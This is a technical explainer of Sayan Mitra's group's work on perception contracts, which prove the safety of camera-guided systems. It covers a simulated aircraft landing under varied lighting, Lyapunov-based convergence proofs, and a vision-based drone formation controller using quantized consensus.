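# Sayan Mitra's case studies: vision-based aircraft landing and drone swarm formation

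## How a perception contract supports a safety proof

A perception contract sets limits on how wrong a vehicle's vision software may be in each situation. Engineers choose limits for which they can prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the errors stay within them, then test whether the real software's errors do. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a system meets its requirements. From ordinary testing, engineers can learn only that no failure has turned up so far.

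Sayan Mitra developed the method with his students and colleagues. He is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where he directs the Center for Autonomy. The case studies cover three flying systems that steer by camera: a simulated aircraft landing on a runway, a real quadcopter landing on a pad, and a group of simulated drones holding a formation.

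### The loop and its difficult part

All three systems run the same loop. A camera takes an image, and vision software turns the image into an estimate of where the vehicle is or which way it points. A controller computes a command from that estimate, the vehicle moves, and the camera takes its next image from the new position. The whole vision pipeline, from image to estimate, is the observer. If x is the true state of the vehicle (position, heading, speed and so on) and e stands for the environment, meaning outside conditions such as ambient light or fog that change the images, then the observer is a function o(x, e) and the loop reads

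x(t+1) = f( x(t), o(x(t), e) ),

where f combines the controller with the physics of the vehicle.

Engineers usually have explicit formulas for f, and control theory has decades of methods for analysing it. They have nothing comparable for o. In the aircraft case, a neural network finds key points of the runway in the image, and a geometric algorithm then computes the aircraft's position and orientation from those points. Researchers can do little with this pipeline except run it on images and record the outputs.

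The deeper problem is that nobody can write down what the pipeline should do. This was already clear in lane keeping, where the method began. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues pointed out that a "lane" is hard to define in terms of pixel brightness, while the requirement that the car stay between the lines can be written as one inequality. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues gave the method its current name in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023).

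A single error figure is also not enough, because the observer's errors vary with both the state and the environment. A runway looks different from two kilometres away than from two hundred metres, and from the same spot it looks different at noon than under a low sun. Hsieh and colleagues thought the environment's influence on the image was so poorly understood that they chose not to prove anything about the camera.

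The project can work because the observer estimates a physical quantity that has a true value. A simulator provides that value exactly, and a laboratory with good position sensors can measure it at greater cost. Anyone with such data can calculate how far off an estimate was, even though no one can specify a correct function from images to estimates. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the everyday example of a driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. The driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

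### The definition

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines the perception contract used for the aircraft. The definition uses a requirement R, which is the set of states the vehicle must stay in to count as safe, along with a set of starting states, a set E of environments, and a working region W of states over which the contract must hold. A perception contract is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, subject to two conditions.

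- **Conformance:** for every state x in W and every environment e in E, the real estimate o(x, e) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the vehicle begins in any of the starting states and receives, at each step, any estimate whatever from M(x), it never leaves R.

The real observer appears only in the first condition. The second replaces it with M, leaving a control system whose sensor noise has known limits. Existing tools can analyse such a system. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, class the approach as assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers verify one component on stated assumptions about another. They add that such contracts guarantee nothing once the visual conditions differ from those the contract was based on.

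Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier but correctness harder to prove. If M(x) contained every conceivable estimate, any observer would conform, but correctness would fail because the controller would have to cope with estimates that bear no relation to where the vehicle is. Shrinking M(x) to the single true value would make the proof as easy as it is with perfect perception, but no real camera would conform. Hsieh and colleagues mention another useless choice, the exact set of estimates that the observer produces across all environments. The observer conforms to that set by definition, but the set merely restates the unknown function. A useful contract has to be simple enough to analyse, wide enough to include the real errors and narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

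Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that neural-network verifiers cannot establish a perception contract. These verifiers take a set of inputs to a network, typically all images within a small distance of a given image, and prove that every output falls in some target set. A perception contract instead relates the true state to the estimate. The network receives an image, not the true state, and no formula specifies which images correspond to which state. Astorga and colleagues compare the true state to a "ghost variable", which programmers add to a specification to reason about a program that has no access to it. Researchers therefore check conformance on samples, which can support it but cannot prove it for every state and environment.

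### The proof

The main proposition of Li and colleagues is that if W contains every state the real vehicle can reach, and M is a perception contract, then the real vehicle stays in R in every environment in E. They prove it by induction on time steps.

Let Reach(t) be the reachable set at step t for the system with M in place of the observer. It contains every state the vehicle could be in at that step, starting from any of its starting states and receiving any estimates that M permits along the way.

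1. At step 0 the real vehicle is in one of the starting states, and these make up Reach(0).
2. Suppose that at step t the real state x(t) lies in Reach(t). The real vehicle can reach x(t), so x(t) lies in W, and conformance applies there: the actual estimate o(x(t), e) is one of the estimates in M(x(t)).
3. The next real state is f applied to x(t) and that estimate. Since Reach(t+1) contains the result of applying f to x(t) with every estimate in M(x(t)), it contains this result too.
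4. So the real state lies in Reach(t) at every step. Correctness says that every Reach(t) lies inside R, and therefore the real vehicle never leaves R.

These steps don't depend on how the observer works internally. It could be a neural network, a particle filter or a person calling out estimates. But the argument relies on conformance at every step, so it fails if even one estimate falls outside M(x), even if the vehicle then flies on without trouble.

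Step 2 relies on W containing every state the real vehicle can reach, yet the proof is supposed to establish where the vehicle can go. Li and colleagues address this apparent circularity by pointing out that W can be a very crude over-estimate. A vehicle's top speed alone limits where it can be after one minute. Engineers could use that limit to take W to be a large block of airspace, build a contract that holds throughout the block, and use it to prove that the aircraft keeps to a corridor many times narrower. The argument is not circular because it derives a tight bound on the vehicle's position from a loose one. However, the observer has to conform over the whole block, including places the aircraft will never visit.

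The assumption can also be dropped entirely if every computed Reach(t) lies inside W, because the induction then proves it: the real state is in Reach(t), hence in W, so conformance applies. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a similar idea in its definition. It requires conformance only on R and restates correctness as a condition on a single step: from any state in R, with any estimate in M(x), the next state is again in R. A vehicle that starts in R then stays there, so the proof doesn't have to assume in advance where the vehicle will be. In this version, R has to meet a stricter condition. An aircraft at the edge of a landing corridor with its nose pointing outwards will leave the corridor on the next step however good its estimate is, so R has to exclude such states. In control theory, a set that the vehicle can always remain inside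 is called an invariant set.

### A one-dimensional example

Take a vehicle that moves along a line, with x its signed distance from the centre. At each step the controller removes half of the estimated distance x̂, so the next position is

x' = x − 0.5 x̂.

The requirement is |x| ≤ 1. The contract allows the estimate to be off by at most 0.2 + 0.1|x|, which is 0.2 at the centre and 0.3 at the edge.

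Write the estimate as x̂ = x + d, where d is the error. Then x' = 0.5x − 0.5d, and

|x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5(0.2 + 0.1|x|) = 0.55|x| + 0.1.

For any |x| ≤ 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.65. A vehicle that starts within the requirement therefore stays within it after one step and, by induction, after every later step. The proof covers every observer whose errors satisfy the contract, including one that errs in the worst possible direction at every step.

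The same inequality shows how the reachable set shrinks. A vehicle that starts anywhere within 1 of the centre is within 0.65 after one step, about 0.46 after two and about 0.35 after three, and the bound approaches 0.22. A contract that varies with the state gives a tighter long-run bound than a flat one. With a flat error limit of 0.3, the largest error the varying contract allows anywhere in the range, the bound would also be 0.65 after the first step, but it would then approach 0.3.

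If fog raises the constant in the contract from 0.2 to 1.2, the inequality becomes |x'| ≤ 0.55|x| + 0.6. At the edge of the requirement the bound is then 1.15, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the proof fails. It also fails from the exact centre, where the bound grows to 0.6, then 0.93, then 1.11. The one-step proof works only if the constant is at most 0.9.

The vehicle may still be safe in fog. It would reach 1.15 only if the observer estimated its position as −0.3, on the other side of the centre, when it was actually at x = 1. The contract permits that estimate, but the real observer may never produce it. An engineer could look for a narrower contract that still covers the errors in fog, redesign the controller, or exclude dense fog from E and prove safety for clearer air. The aircraft-landing study automates the last of these.

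The example also shows that the choice of requirement matters as much as the quality of the camera. Suppose the vehicle must never move further from the centre. With perfect perception it would meet this requirement, since x' = 0.5x. Under the original contract, the inequality guarantees this only when |x| is at least about 0.22, and at the centre any non-zero error pushes the vehicle outwards. The same problem arose early in research on lane keeping. Hsieh and colleagues required that a car's tracking error never grow, and their method performed worst in the middle of the lane, where the car was in least danger. Astorga and colleagues let the error grow slightly while it remained below a threshold, which made contracts possible in the middle of the lane.

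### Modelling the camera instead

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) object to replacing the vision system with an approximation tested only on samples, and they cite the lane-keeping work of Mitra's group as an example. They also study a landing aircraft, but they supply the missing formula from the aircraft's state to the camera image. They treat the runway as two straight lines and the camera as an ideal pinhole, so geometry alone determines which pixels the lines cross. They rewrite this calculation as a neural network with hand-set weights and join it to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's state and returns a command, and a standard verifier can check it.

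The resulting guarantee is stronger because it covers every image the camera model can produce, rather than relying on a sample. Li and colleagues concede this, but note that building the camera model takes expertise and that the model serves only one application. The model in *NNLander-VeriF* is also very simple. Its images measure 16 by 16 pixels, each either black or white, and the method cannot represent image noise. By comparison, the lane-detection network that Hsieh and colleagues studied takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. With this approach too, it is an empirical question whether a real camera on a hazy morning produces the images that the geometry predicts.

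Later work has tried to make the camera model less restrictive. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) construct a mapping from states to images that verification tools can bound, and apply it to benchmark control problems. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), from Mitra's group, compute a set containing every image that a camera moving through a continuous range of positions could take of a reconstructed three-dimensional scene.

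## Finding the light in which a camera-guided aircraft lands safely

One way to make the failed proof work in the one-dimensional example was to exclude dense fog from the environments. In 2023 Mitra's group turned this step into an algorithm called DaRePC ("data and requirement guided perception contract") and tried it on a simulated aircraft landing system named AutoLand. The algorithm starts with a wide range of lighting conditions and removes those in which the vision software does badly, until it can prove that the aircraft meets its requirement in the rest. Engineers usually have to assume the range of environments in which a system should work safely, which they call its operational design domain. Mitra and colleagues describe DaRePC as a way to discover it.

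### The aircraft and its requirement

Many airports lack an instrument landing system, the expensive ground equipment that guides aircraft down by radio. A system like AutoLand would let an aircraft land there using a forward-facing camera. Six numbers describe the aircraft's state: three position coordinates, the yaw (the direction of the nose seen from above), the pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and the speed. The reference path begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m above the ground. It descends at 3° and a constant 10 m/s, about a third of a light aircraft's typical approach speed, so the approach takes a little under four minutes.

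The neural network that finds the runway's key points is a U-Net, a type first designed for medical images. The geometric algorithm, called perspective-n-point, uses the known positions of those points on the ground to calculate the camera position and orientation from which they would appear at the marked pixels. This gives an estimate of everything in the state except the speed. When the aircraft is far from the runway, the key points are close together in the image, and a one-pixel error shifts the estimated position by more metres than it would near the runway. Bad light can make the network mark a runway corner in the wrong place, and the algorithm then calculates a wrong position from it.

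The group simulated the aircraft's motion and rendered the camera images by computer, but it ran the actual vision code on those images.

The aircraft must stay inside a sequence of boxes, one for each time step, which shrink as it nears the runway. An aircraft that leaves its box violates this requirement and has to abandon the approach, which is costly but doesn't necessarily mean a crash.

The environment consists of two numbers, the ambient light intensity, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.2, and the angle of the sun to the runway, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6° to 34°). In the nominal environment, ambient light is 1.0 and the sun's angle is 0. The group already knew that the aircraft could land safely in this environment from at least one starting state.

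### How the search works

DaRePC takes a set of starting states, the full range of environments, the nominal environment and the requirement. It then goes through these steps:

1. Draw random pairs of a true state and an environment, render the camera image for each pair, and run the observer on it.
2. Fit the centre of the contract by regression, which predicts the observer's typical estimate from the true state.
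3. Measure how far each sampled estimate lies from that centre, and fit the contract's radius to these distances by quantile regression. Ordinary regression fits a curve through the average of the data. Quantile regression fits a curve that has a chosen share of the data below it, here 91%.
4. Compute the reachable set at every time step, with the contract in place of the observer. The group used its own software library, Verse, for this.
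5. Compare the reachable set with the box for each step. If it always lies inside, accept the starting states. If at some step it lies completely outside, return the starting states and the current environments as a counterexample. If it lies partly outside, split the starting states into smaller sets, shrink the range of environments towards the nominal one, fit a new contract and check again.

The regression fits the centre to the estimates rather than to the true state, so the contract can account for a consistent bias. If the observer consistently places the aircraft 5 m too high at a certain distance, the permitted estimates there will centre on a height 5 m too high, and the radius only has to cover the scatter around that height.

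If a reachable set lies partly inside a box and partly outside it, the comparison is inconclusive. The contract may be too loose, as in the fog example, or the starting set may mix good starting points with bad ones. Splitting the states and shrinking the environments both make the reachable set smaller, which makes a clear answer more likely. A counterexample, by contrast, requires every motion that the contract permits to miss the box at the same time step, so if the contract covers the observer's errors, the aircraft will fail from every state in the starting set.

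The algorithm narrows the range of environments by discarding the lighting conditions in which the vision-based estimates are furthest from the truth, along with the samples taken there. It does not first check whether an aircraft would fail in those conditions. It always keeps the nominal environment.

### How many samples a contract needs

The group wanted a contract that covers at least 90% of the observer's estimates, but it could measure coverage only on samples. Write p for the true share of estimates inside the contract and p̂ for the share in n independent samples, which is the empirical conformance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the sample flatters the contract by ε or more:

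Pr( p̂ − p ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For the landing study, the group chose δ = 0.1% and ε = 1%. Since ln(1000) is about 6.91, the formula gives 6.91 / 0.0002, or about 34,500 samples, and the group used 40,000. With ε at 1%, the contract must cover 91% of the samples to support a claim of 90%.

In this formula, higher confidence requires far fewer extra samples than higher precision. Cutting δ to a tenth of its value adds about 11,500 samples, while cutting ε to a tenth multiplies the number by 100, to almost 3.5 million. The formula does not include the number of state variables, so a more complicated aircraft would need no more samples for the same statement about average coverage.

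The argument has a gap, though, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, and the algorithm measures conformance on the same samples it used to fit the contract. A fitted curve tends to match its own data slightly better than new data. The difference is probably small with tens of thousands of samples and a simple regression, but a strict guarantee would need a fresh set of samples.

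### When the search is sure to end

The group proved that DaRePC always stops, either with a contract that meets the requirement or with a genuine counterexample. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The contract covers every estimate that the observer can produce in the current range of environments.
- As that range closes in on the nominal environment, the contract closes in on the observer's actual output there.
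- The computed reachable set narrows to a single path as the starting states and environments narrow to a point.
- The aircraft meets or violates the requirement with some margin. A path that exactly touched the edge of a box could keep the algorithm splitting forever.

The first assumption doesn't hold in practice, because the algorithm deliberately fits contracts that leave out some of the estimates. A counterexample might therefore be false, and the group checked its counterexamples by simulation. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful answer, because the algorithm could shrink the range to almost nothing around the nominal light and still satisfy the theorem.

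The group tested the second assumption on 80,000 samples, comparing the contracts after zero, three and six rounds of shrinking. Each contract lay inside the one before it, and even the smallest contained the observer's estimates in nominal light. Six rounds discarded about a fifth of the samples. The nesting also matters because once DaRePC has accepted a set of starting states, it doesn't recheck them when later rounds change the contract. This is sound if each new contract permits only estimates that the old one also permitted. The contracts in this test met that condition, but the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee it.

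### The map of safe light

The group ran the search from two sets of starting states. In the narrower one, the aircraft starts in a block of air 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, with almost exactly the right heading, pitch and speed. After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC found a range of lighting conditions and a contract for which every reachable set fits inside its box, which proves correctness for this contract. The contract's empirical conformance is 92.4%.

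The safe range has an irregular shape. The algorithm rejected most conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, as one might expect, since the detector needs a well-exposed runway. But it also rejected a patch with near-nominal ambient light, between 0.95 and 1.1, and a sun angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians (about 14° to 23°). In these conditions, glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find the runway's key points. At the same sun angles, the observer works reliably in dim ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6 because the sun supplies the missing brightness.

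An engineer who tested the two factors separately could easily miss this. With the sun at its nominal angle, an ambient light level of 1.0 looks good and 0.5 looks poor, but with the sun at 20° the order reverses. A rectangular operational design domain, with one permitted range for light and another for sun angle, would have to either include the patch of glare or exclude many safe lighting conditions.

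Such a map also has a practical advantage over the contract itself. Mitra and colleagues point out that nobody can check conformance during a flight, because the check requires the aircraft's true state. A crew could in principle measure the light and the sun's angle before committing to a landing, but they would first need a way to convert real brightness into the simulator's scale.

The group then simulated landings using the real observer. The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 runs with random starting states from the narrow set and random light from the safe range. One run left the computed reachable set, which can happen because the contract does not cover all of the observer's estimates. Thirty successes in 30 runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. In the light that the algorithm had rejected, 8 of 10 runs violated the requirement.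 The other two met it, although the algorithm had found no proof for that light.

The wider starting set is 30 m long and allows heights from 100 to 140 m. For this set, DaRePC split the starting states five times and shrank the environments eight times before returning a counterexample. All 30 simulated runs from the resulting region failed. Poor light can't be the whole explanation, because the region still includes the nominal environment, which the algorithm never discards. The controller is a plausible cause, and one that better vision software would not fix. At 10 m/s its published settings remove only about 1% of a height error per second, so an aircraft that starts 20 m too high would still be about 11 m too high after a minute, while the boxes keep shrinking.

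The same study also applied DaRePC to a simulated drone flying through a series of gates. The model had 12 state variables, and the environment consisted of fog and ambient light. The observer was a particle filter, which keeps many estimates of the drone's position and gives more weight to those that match the camera image. The filter was so sensitive to conditions that the group lowered the target conformance to 70%. Even so, the drone was safe in all 20 test runs inside the environments the algorithm found, and it violated the requirement in 19 of 20 runs outside them.

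### Proving that the aircraft returns to its path

A proof that the aircraft stays inside a sequence of boxes covers one block of starting states and one approach. But in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that an aircraft using AutoLand converges to within 3.6 m of the reference path from anywhere in a region around it. They attribute the 3.6 m limit to the US Federal Aviation Administration.

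They use a Lyapunov function, a standard tool in control theory. It assigns every state a nonnegative number V, which keeps falling as the system moves until the system reaches a target set. The energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction behaves like this. An engineer with such a function can check that V is falling at each state outside the target instead of computing the system's paths. A Lyapunov perception contract also accounts for the camera by requiring V to fall whichever of the permitted estimates the controller receives.

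For the aircraft, Li and colleagues use

V = ½|p|² + 5(1 − cos a) + 5(1 − cos b) + 5(1 − cos c),

where p is the position error in metres and a, b and c are the errors in roll, pitch and yaw. The target set contains all states with V at most 6.48, which is half of 3.6 squared. The angle terms are never negative, so an aircraft in the target set is never more than 3.6 m from its reference position.

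An imperfect camera rules out proving that the aircraft converges all the way to the path, for the same reason that the vehicle in the one-dimensional example could drift outwards near the centre. Further out, that vehicle's distance from the centre served as a Lyapunov function.

The new proof covers some situations that the boxes do not. If a gust throws the aircraft off course, the reachable sets computed beforehand may no longer contain it, in which case the earlier proof no longer applies. The new proof still applies if the aircraft's new position lies in the region the researchers checked, because the Lyapunov function V falls from every state there. The same is true after a single bad estimate. V also limits how far the aircraft can stray on its way back. An aircraft that starts 10 m off the path with no angle errors never gets further than 10 m from it.

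Unlike the boxes, the new proof has no built-in deadline for the aircraft to recover. Li and colleagues require V to fall by at least 0.001 per second outside the target set. Over a 230-second approach, that guarantees a total drop of 0.23, enough to return an aircraft to the target set if it starts about 3.66 m off the path. An aircraft 20 m off starts with V at 200 and would need more than two days at the guaranteed rate. The real aircraft should recover far faster because its controller corrects large errors more strongly, but the theorem establishes only asymptotic stability, which concerns what happens eventually.

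Like the earlier algorithm, the new one, DaReLPC, fits a contract to samples. It then divides the region around the path into a fine grid and uses CROWN, a tool originally built for verifying neural networks, to compute an upper bound on the rate at which V changes in each cell. If the bound is negative in every cell outside the target set, the algorithm accepts the contract. Otherwise it shrinks the range of environments and tries again. It doesn't split starting states or return counterexamples, so its rejection of a lighting condition isn't evidence that the aircraft would fail there.

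The vision task is easier in this version because the observer estimates only the aircraft's position. Onboard sensors such as gyroscopes measure its orientation directly.

Li and colleagues ran the algorithm on two sets of images. The first came from the robot simulator Gazebo, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in the 2023 study. The second came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare, with the light level varied from 0.6 to 1 and the snow level from 0 to 0.4. A light level of 1 with no snow leaves the scene unchanged. On both sets, the algorithm found a contract and a range of environments for which it could establish stability. The safe ranges were again irregular, so two conditions can both be acceptable even if some mixture of them is not. The Google Earth images bring the test closer to real airports, but the flight was still simulated.

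## Proving safe spacing in a camera-guided drone formation

A bad estimate in AutoLand puts only one aircraft out of place, but in a formation, a drone that misjudges its distance to a neighbour moves to the wrong spot, and the drones that position themselves relative to it then move too. In *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control*, first posted in 2022 and published in 2024, Hsieh, Koh and colleagues sought to prove that the whole group reaches its target formation and that neighbours never come too close or drift too far apart on the way.

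The drones form a chain led by drone 0. Each later drone estimates its position relative to the drone before it. Each pair of consecutive drones forms a link, so five drones have four links.

### Comparing two views of the ground

Every drone carries a downward-facing camera. At each step a drone receives its predecessor's image and compares it with its own. The software picks out distinctive points in both images and matches those that show the same spot on the ground. It uses at least eight matched points to calculate the rotation between the two cameras and the direction from one to the other. It then uses the drones' altitude to set the scale, which turns the direction into a relative position in metres.

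The pipeline uses classical computer vision, with no trained neural network. Its errors are still hard to predict because they depend on what lies below the drones and how much of it both cameras capture. As two drones move apart, their views overlap less and the software finds fewer matches, so the estimates get worse as the drones approach a formation wider than their current one.

### Rounding the error away

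The contract for AutoLand permits a range of estimates, and the proof has to follow every command that could result. Hsieh and colleagues avoid this by rounding. Their controller uses a quantizer Q, a function that rounds each relative position to the nearest point of a fixed grid. If the true and the estimated position round to the same grid point, the controller issues exactly the command it would have issued with perfect vision. The perception contract requires this at every step:

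Q(estimated position) = Q(true position).

A grid with equal spacing would suit this camera badly. It would have to be coarse enough for the large errors at 20 m, and would then be needlessly coarse at 3 m. The group instead describes each relative position by a distance r and an angle, and lets the permitted distances grow by a constant factor a, called the step radius:

I(r) = log_a(r), rounded to the nearest whole number, and Q(r) = a^I(r).

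For the angles, the grid has M equally spaced directions.

With a = 1.21, the twelfth grid distance is 1.21¹², or about 9.85 m. Distances round to the nearest grid point on a logarithmic scale, so the boundaries around each grid point lie a factor of 1.1 (the square root of a) above and below it. A drone 9.85 m from its predecessor can therefore perceive any distance from about 8.95 m to 10.83 m without its command changing. At the grid distance of 2.59 m, the permitted range is only 2.36 m to 2.85 m.

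### Turning distances into whole numbers

The logarithmic grid also simplifies the controller. For each link, let z be the number of grid steps by which the current distance exceeds the target distance. At each time step the controller picks two links i and j at random and updates them:

z_i' = z_i + round( ω(z_j − z_i) )

z_j' = z_j + round( ω(z_i − z_j) )

Here ω is a fixed weight between ½ and ¾. When distances are in metres, the controller multiplies and divides them and takes weighted geometric means. Taking logarithms turns these operations into adding and subtracting whole numbers.

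Kashyap, Başar and Srikant (2007) had already analysed this rule in *Quantized consensus*. They studied networks in which every node holds a whole number and exchanges values only with its neighbours, such as linked processors dividing up indivisible tasks. They proved that the numbers end up as equal as whole numbers can be, while their sum stays the same.

Suppose four drones should fly 5.56 m apart, which is nine grid steps at a = 1.21. With ω = 0.6, a run could go like this:

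| Links updated | Errors in grid steps | Distances in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, −1, −2 | 9.85, 4.59, 3.80 |
| First and second | 1, 1, −2 | 6.73, 6.73, 3.80 |
| Second and third | 1, −1, 0 | 6.73, 4.59, 5.56 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 0 | 5.56, 5.56, 5.56 |

The limits on ω matter when two errors are close together. A weight above ½ makes two links exchange their errors when these differ by one. Without this exchange, errors of 1, 0 and −1 would never change, since no neighbouring links differ by enough to average. Swapping the last two gives 1, −1 and 0, and the next update can cancel the 1 against the −1. A weight below ¾ ensures that errors differing by two or more move closer together. Kashyap and colleagues also exclude fractions with an even denominator, because these can produce a value exactly halfway between two whole numbers, and rounding it could change the sum.

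The random choice of links also matters. Kashyap and colleagues give an example in which three nodes in a ring are updated in a fixed order and the values circulate without ever evening out.

### The three theorems

All three theorems assume that the perception contract holds at every step. The first is that the drones converge to the target formation if the errors sum to zero at the start. Averaging preserves this sum, so the system can settle only when every error is zero.

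The second theorem concerns safe distance. An update never produces an error larger than the largest starting error or smaller than the smallest, so a limit on the starting errors holds for the whole flight. With safe distances between 2 m and 20 m and a = 1.21, the bounds round to grid steps 4 and 16, and the theorem guarantees that every link stays strictly between them. If the target is 5.56 m for every link, each link may start anywhere from four steps too short (2.59 m) to six steps too long (17.45 m).

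The theorem allows much less error when the target spacing is uneven. Swaps can carry an error from a long link to a short one, so every link's error has to be small enough for both the shortest and the longest link in the target. With target distances of 2.59 m and 11.92 m, which are steps 5 and 13, the theorem allows starting errors of only 0, 1 or 2 steps. These can sum to zero only if they are all zero, so the theorem covers only drones that are already in formation. Hsieh and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose the closest and farthest target distances with care.

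The third theorem bounds the expected number of steps T before the formation converges:

E[T] ≤ (Δ²/8) × N(N² − 1)(N − 1)/4,

where N is the number of links and Δ is the larger of two numbers, the grid steps between the distance limits and M − 1. For five drones N is 4. With distances of 2 m to 20 m, a = 1.21 and 12 directions, the two numbers are 12 and 11, so Δ is 12. The bound is 18 × 45, or 810 steps.

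This limit applies to the average number of updates rather than the time in seconds, and an individual run can exceed it. It is also slightly too low to guarantee for the whole formation, which has converged only when both the distances and the angles have. The expected time for both can exceed the larger of the two expected times but not their sum, which gives a limit of about 1,490 steps.

The formula gives 25,920 steps for ten drones, 32 times as many as for five. It grows roughly as N⁴, but the true growth is slower. In *An Upper Bound on the Convergence Time for Quantized Consensus*, Shang, Cuff and colleagues (2014) proved that the expected time for this kind of algorithm grows no faster than N³ log N on any network.

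### What the drones must do exactly

If the errors sum to zero, the rounded starting distances in metres have the same product as the target distances. An operator therefore can't send a given group of drones into just any formation. The drones in the worked example can reach 5.56 m on every link, but not 6.73 m. With a target of 6.73 m, their errors would sum to −3, and every link would settle one grid step short, at 5.56 m. If the sum didn't divide evenly among the links, some would end up one step longer than others, and the links would keep swapping errors indefinitely.

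The convergence theorem in Hsieh and colleagues' paper is not true as stated, because its condition on the angles is too weak. The condition requires the starting angles and the target angles to have the same total, ignoring full turns. Suppose each of four links points 90° away from its target direction. The errors total 360°, which counts as zero, so the condition holds. But the errors are equal, so averaging them changes nothing, and the formation stays turned by 90° forever. The paper doesn't mention this case. The argument does work if the angular errors add up to exactly zero, each is smaller than 90°, and the controller measures the difference between two angles the short way round.

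The drones must also be exactly on grid points. If a drone is 10.8 m from its predecessor, the true distance rounds to 9.85 m, but an estimate 10 cm too long rounds to the next grid distance, 11.92 m, and breaks the contract. Real drones drift, and this controller can't correct small drifts because it discards any difference smaller than a grid step.

Each update is supposed to change only two links. If those links are neighbours, every drone further down the chain has to move by the same amount as the last drone in them. The theorems assume this coordinated movement. They also cover only the positions at each time step, not the flight in between. With 12 directions and ω = 0.6, one update can turn a link through 120°. If two drones 2.59 m apart made that turn by flying in straight lines at steady speeds, they would pass within 1.3 m of each other.

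Finally, Hsieh and colleagues assume that the drones take their pictures at the same instant and exchange them without delay. They call this an idealization and propose treating a fixed delay as extra perception error, bounded by how far the drones can move relative to each other in that time. The proposal is sound, but the extra error uses up part of what the contract allows. For two drones closing at 1 m/s, a 0.2 s delay adds 0.2 m of error. The contract has room for about 0.9 m on the near side at 9.85 m, but only 0.24 m at 2.59 m.

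### Drones that are not neighbours

The safe-distance theorem covers only consecutive drones. If drone 1 is 5 m from drone 0 at an angle of 0°, and drone 2 is 5 m from drone 1 at 180°, then drones 0 and 2 are in the same place. The state still counts as safe because each consecutive pair is 5 m apart. Hsieh and colleagues don't discuss this example, but it follows from their definition of the safe set.

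A formation can also reach such a state from a start that meets the conditions of both the convergence theorem and the safe-distance theorem. For example, suppose five drones are meant to form a straight line, with every link 5.56 m long and pointing at 90°. They start with the right distances, but their links point at 0°, 150°, 180° and 30°, and the closest two drones are about 2.9 m apart. The angular errors of the second and third links differ by one grid step, so if the controller picks those two links, it swaps their errors. The links then point at 0°, 180°, 150° and 30°, which puts drone 2 exactly where drone 0 is.

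Flying the drones at different altitudes would avoid the collision, but the model is two-dimensional and has no such rule. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves separation for every pair of drones in a swarm, even if the swarm loses or gains members during the flight. That proof assumes exact position sensing, the assumption Hsieh and colleagues set out to remove.

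### Measuring the step radius

The group used AirSim, a photorealistic drone simulator, to find a suitable value of a. They fixed one drone in place, put a second at 10,000 random positions between 2 m and 20 m away, and ran the vision pipeline on each pair of images. This measured the observer at separate positions, not during a formation flight.

The perceived distances scattered more widely as the true distance grew, and a logarithmic grid suits this pattern. The errors rose sharply beyond about 15 m. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this rise to image pairs with fewer than eight matched points, too few for the geometric calculation.

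On a logarithmic scale, the contract is a band of constant width around the true distance, and *a* sets the width. Covering every sample could make the band too wide for the safety proof, so the group fitted one band to 99% of the samples and a narrower one to 90%. The proof does not account for the estimates outside the band. The same value of *a* also applies at every distance, so poor estimates beyond 15 m make the grid coarser even for drones that are only 3 m apart. Shortening the maximum distance might therefore strengthen the result more than improving the software would.

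The group then repeated the measurements at five fog levels. Fog hides the points that the software needs to match, and in one mountain scene the densest fog in their comparison left only one match. The fitted value of a grew faster than exponentially with the fog level, and the value needed for 99% of samples grew more than the value for 90%.

A larger *a* leaves fewer grid points between the safety limits. With limits of 2 m and 20 m and *a* = 3, the theorem covers only drones that already fly 9 m apart on every link. At *a* = 10, it covers none. Hsieh and colleagues found that in thick enough fog, *a* was too large for the theorem to guarantee safety from any starting state. As in the one-dimensional example, the drones might still be safe even though the proof fails.

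### Losing sight of another vehicle

The formation proof requires an estimate on every link at every step, so it doesn't cover a drone that loses its view of the shared ground. *Visual Tracking with Intermittent Visibility* (Li, Yang and Mitra, 2024; presented at a conference in 2026) addresses a related problem, in which one drone follows another by camera and sometimes loses sight of it. When the target disappears, the pursuer computes everywhere the target could be 1.5 seconds later, given a limit on its acceleration, and backs off to a point from which the camera can see that whole region.

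The tracking error can grow during this recovery. Li and colleagues prove that the error still settles within a bound if the pursuer keeps the target in view between losses for an average time longer than ln(μ + δ)/(2λ). Here λ describes how fast the error shrinks during tracking, μ is the factor by which one recovery can multiply the error, and δ is a positive margin. The theorem also allows each recovery to add a fixed amount to the error. It assumes that the pursuer always reaches its recovery point in time, which the group checked only by experiment.

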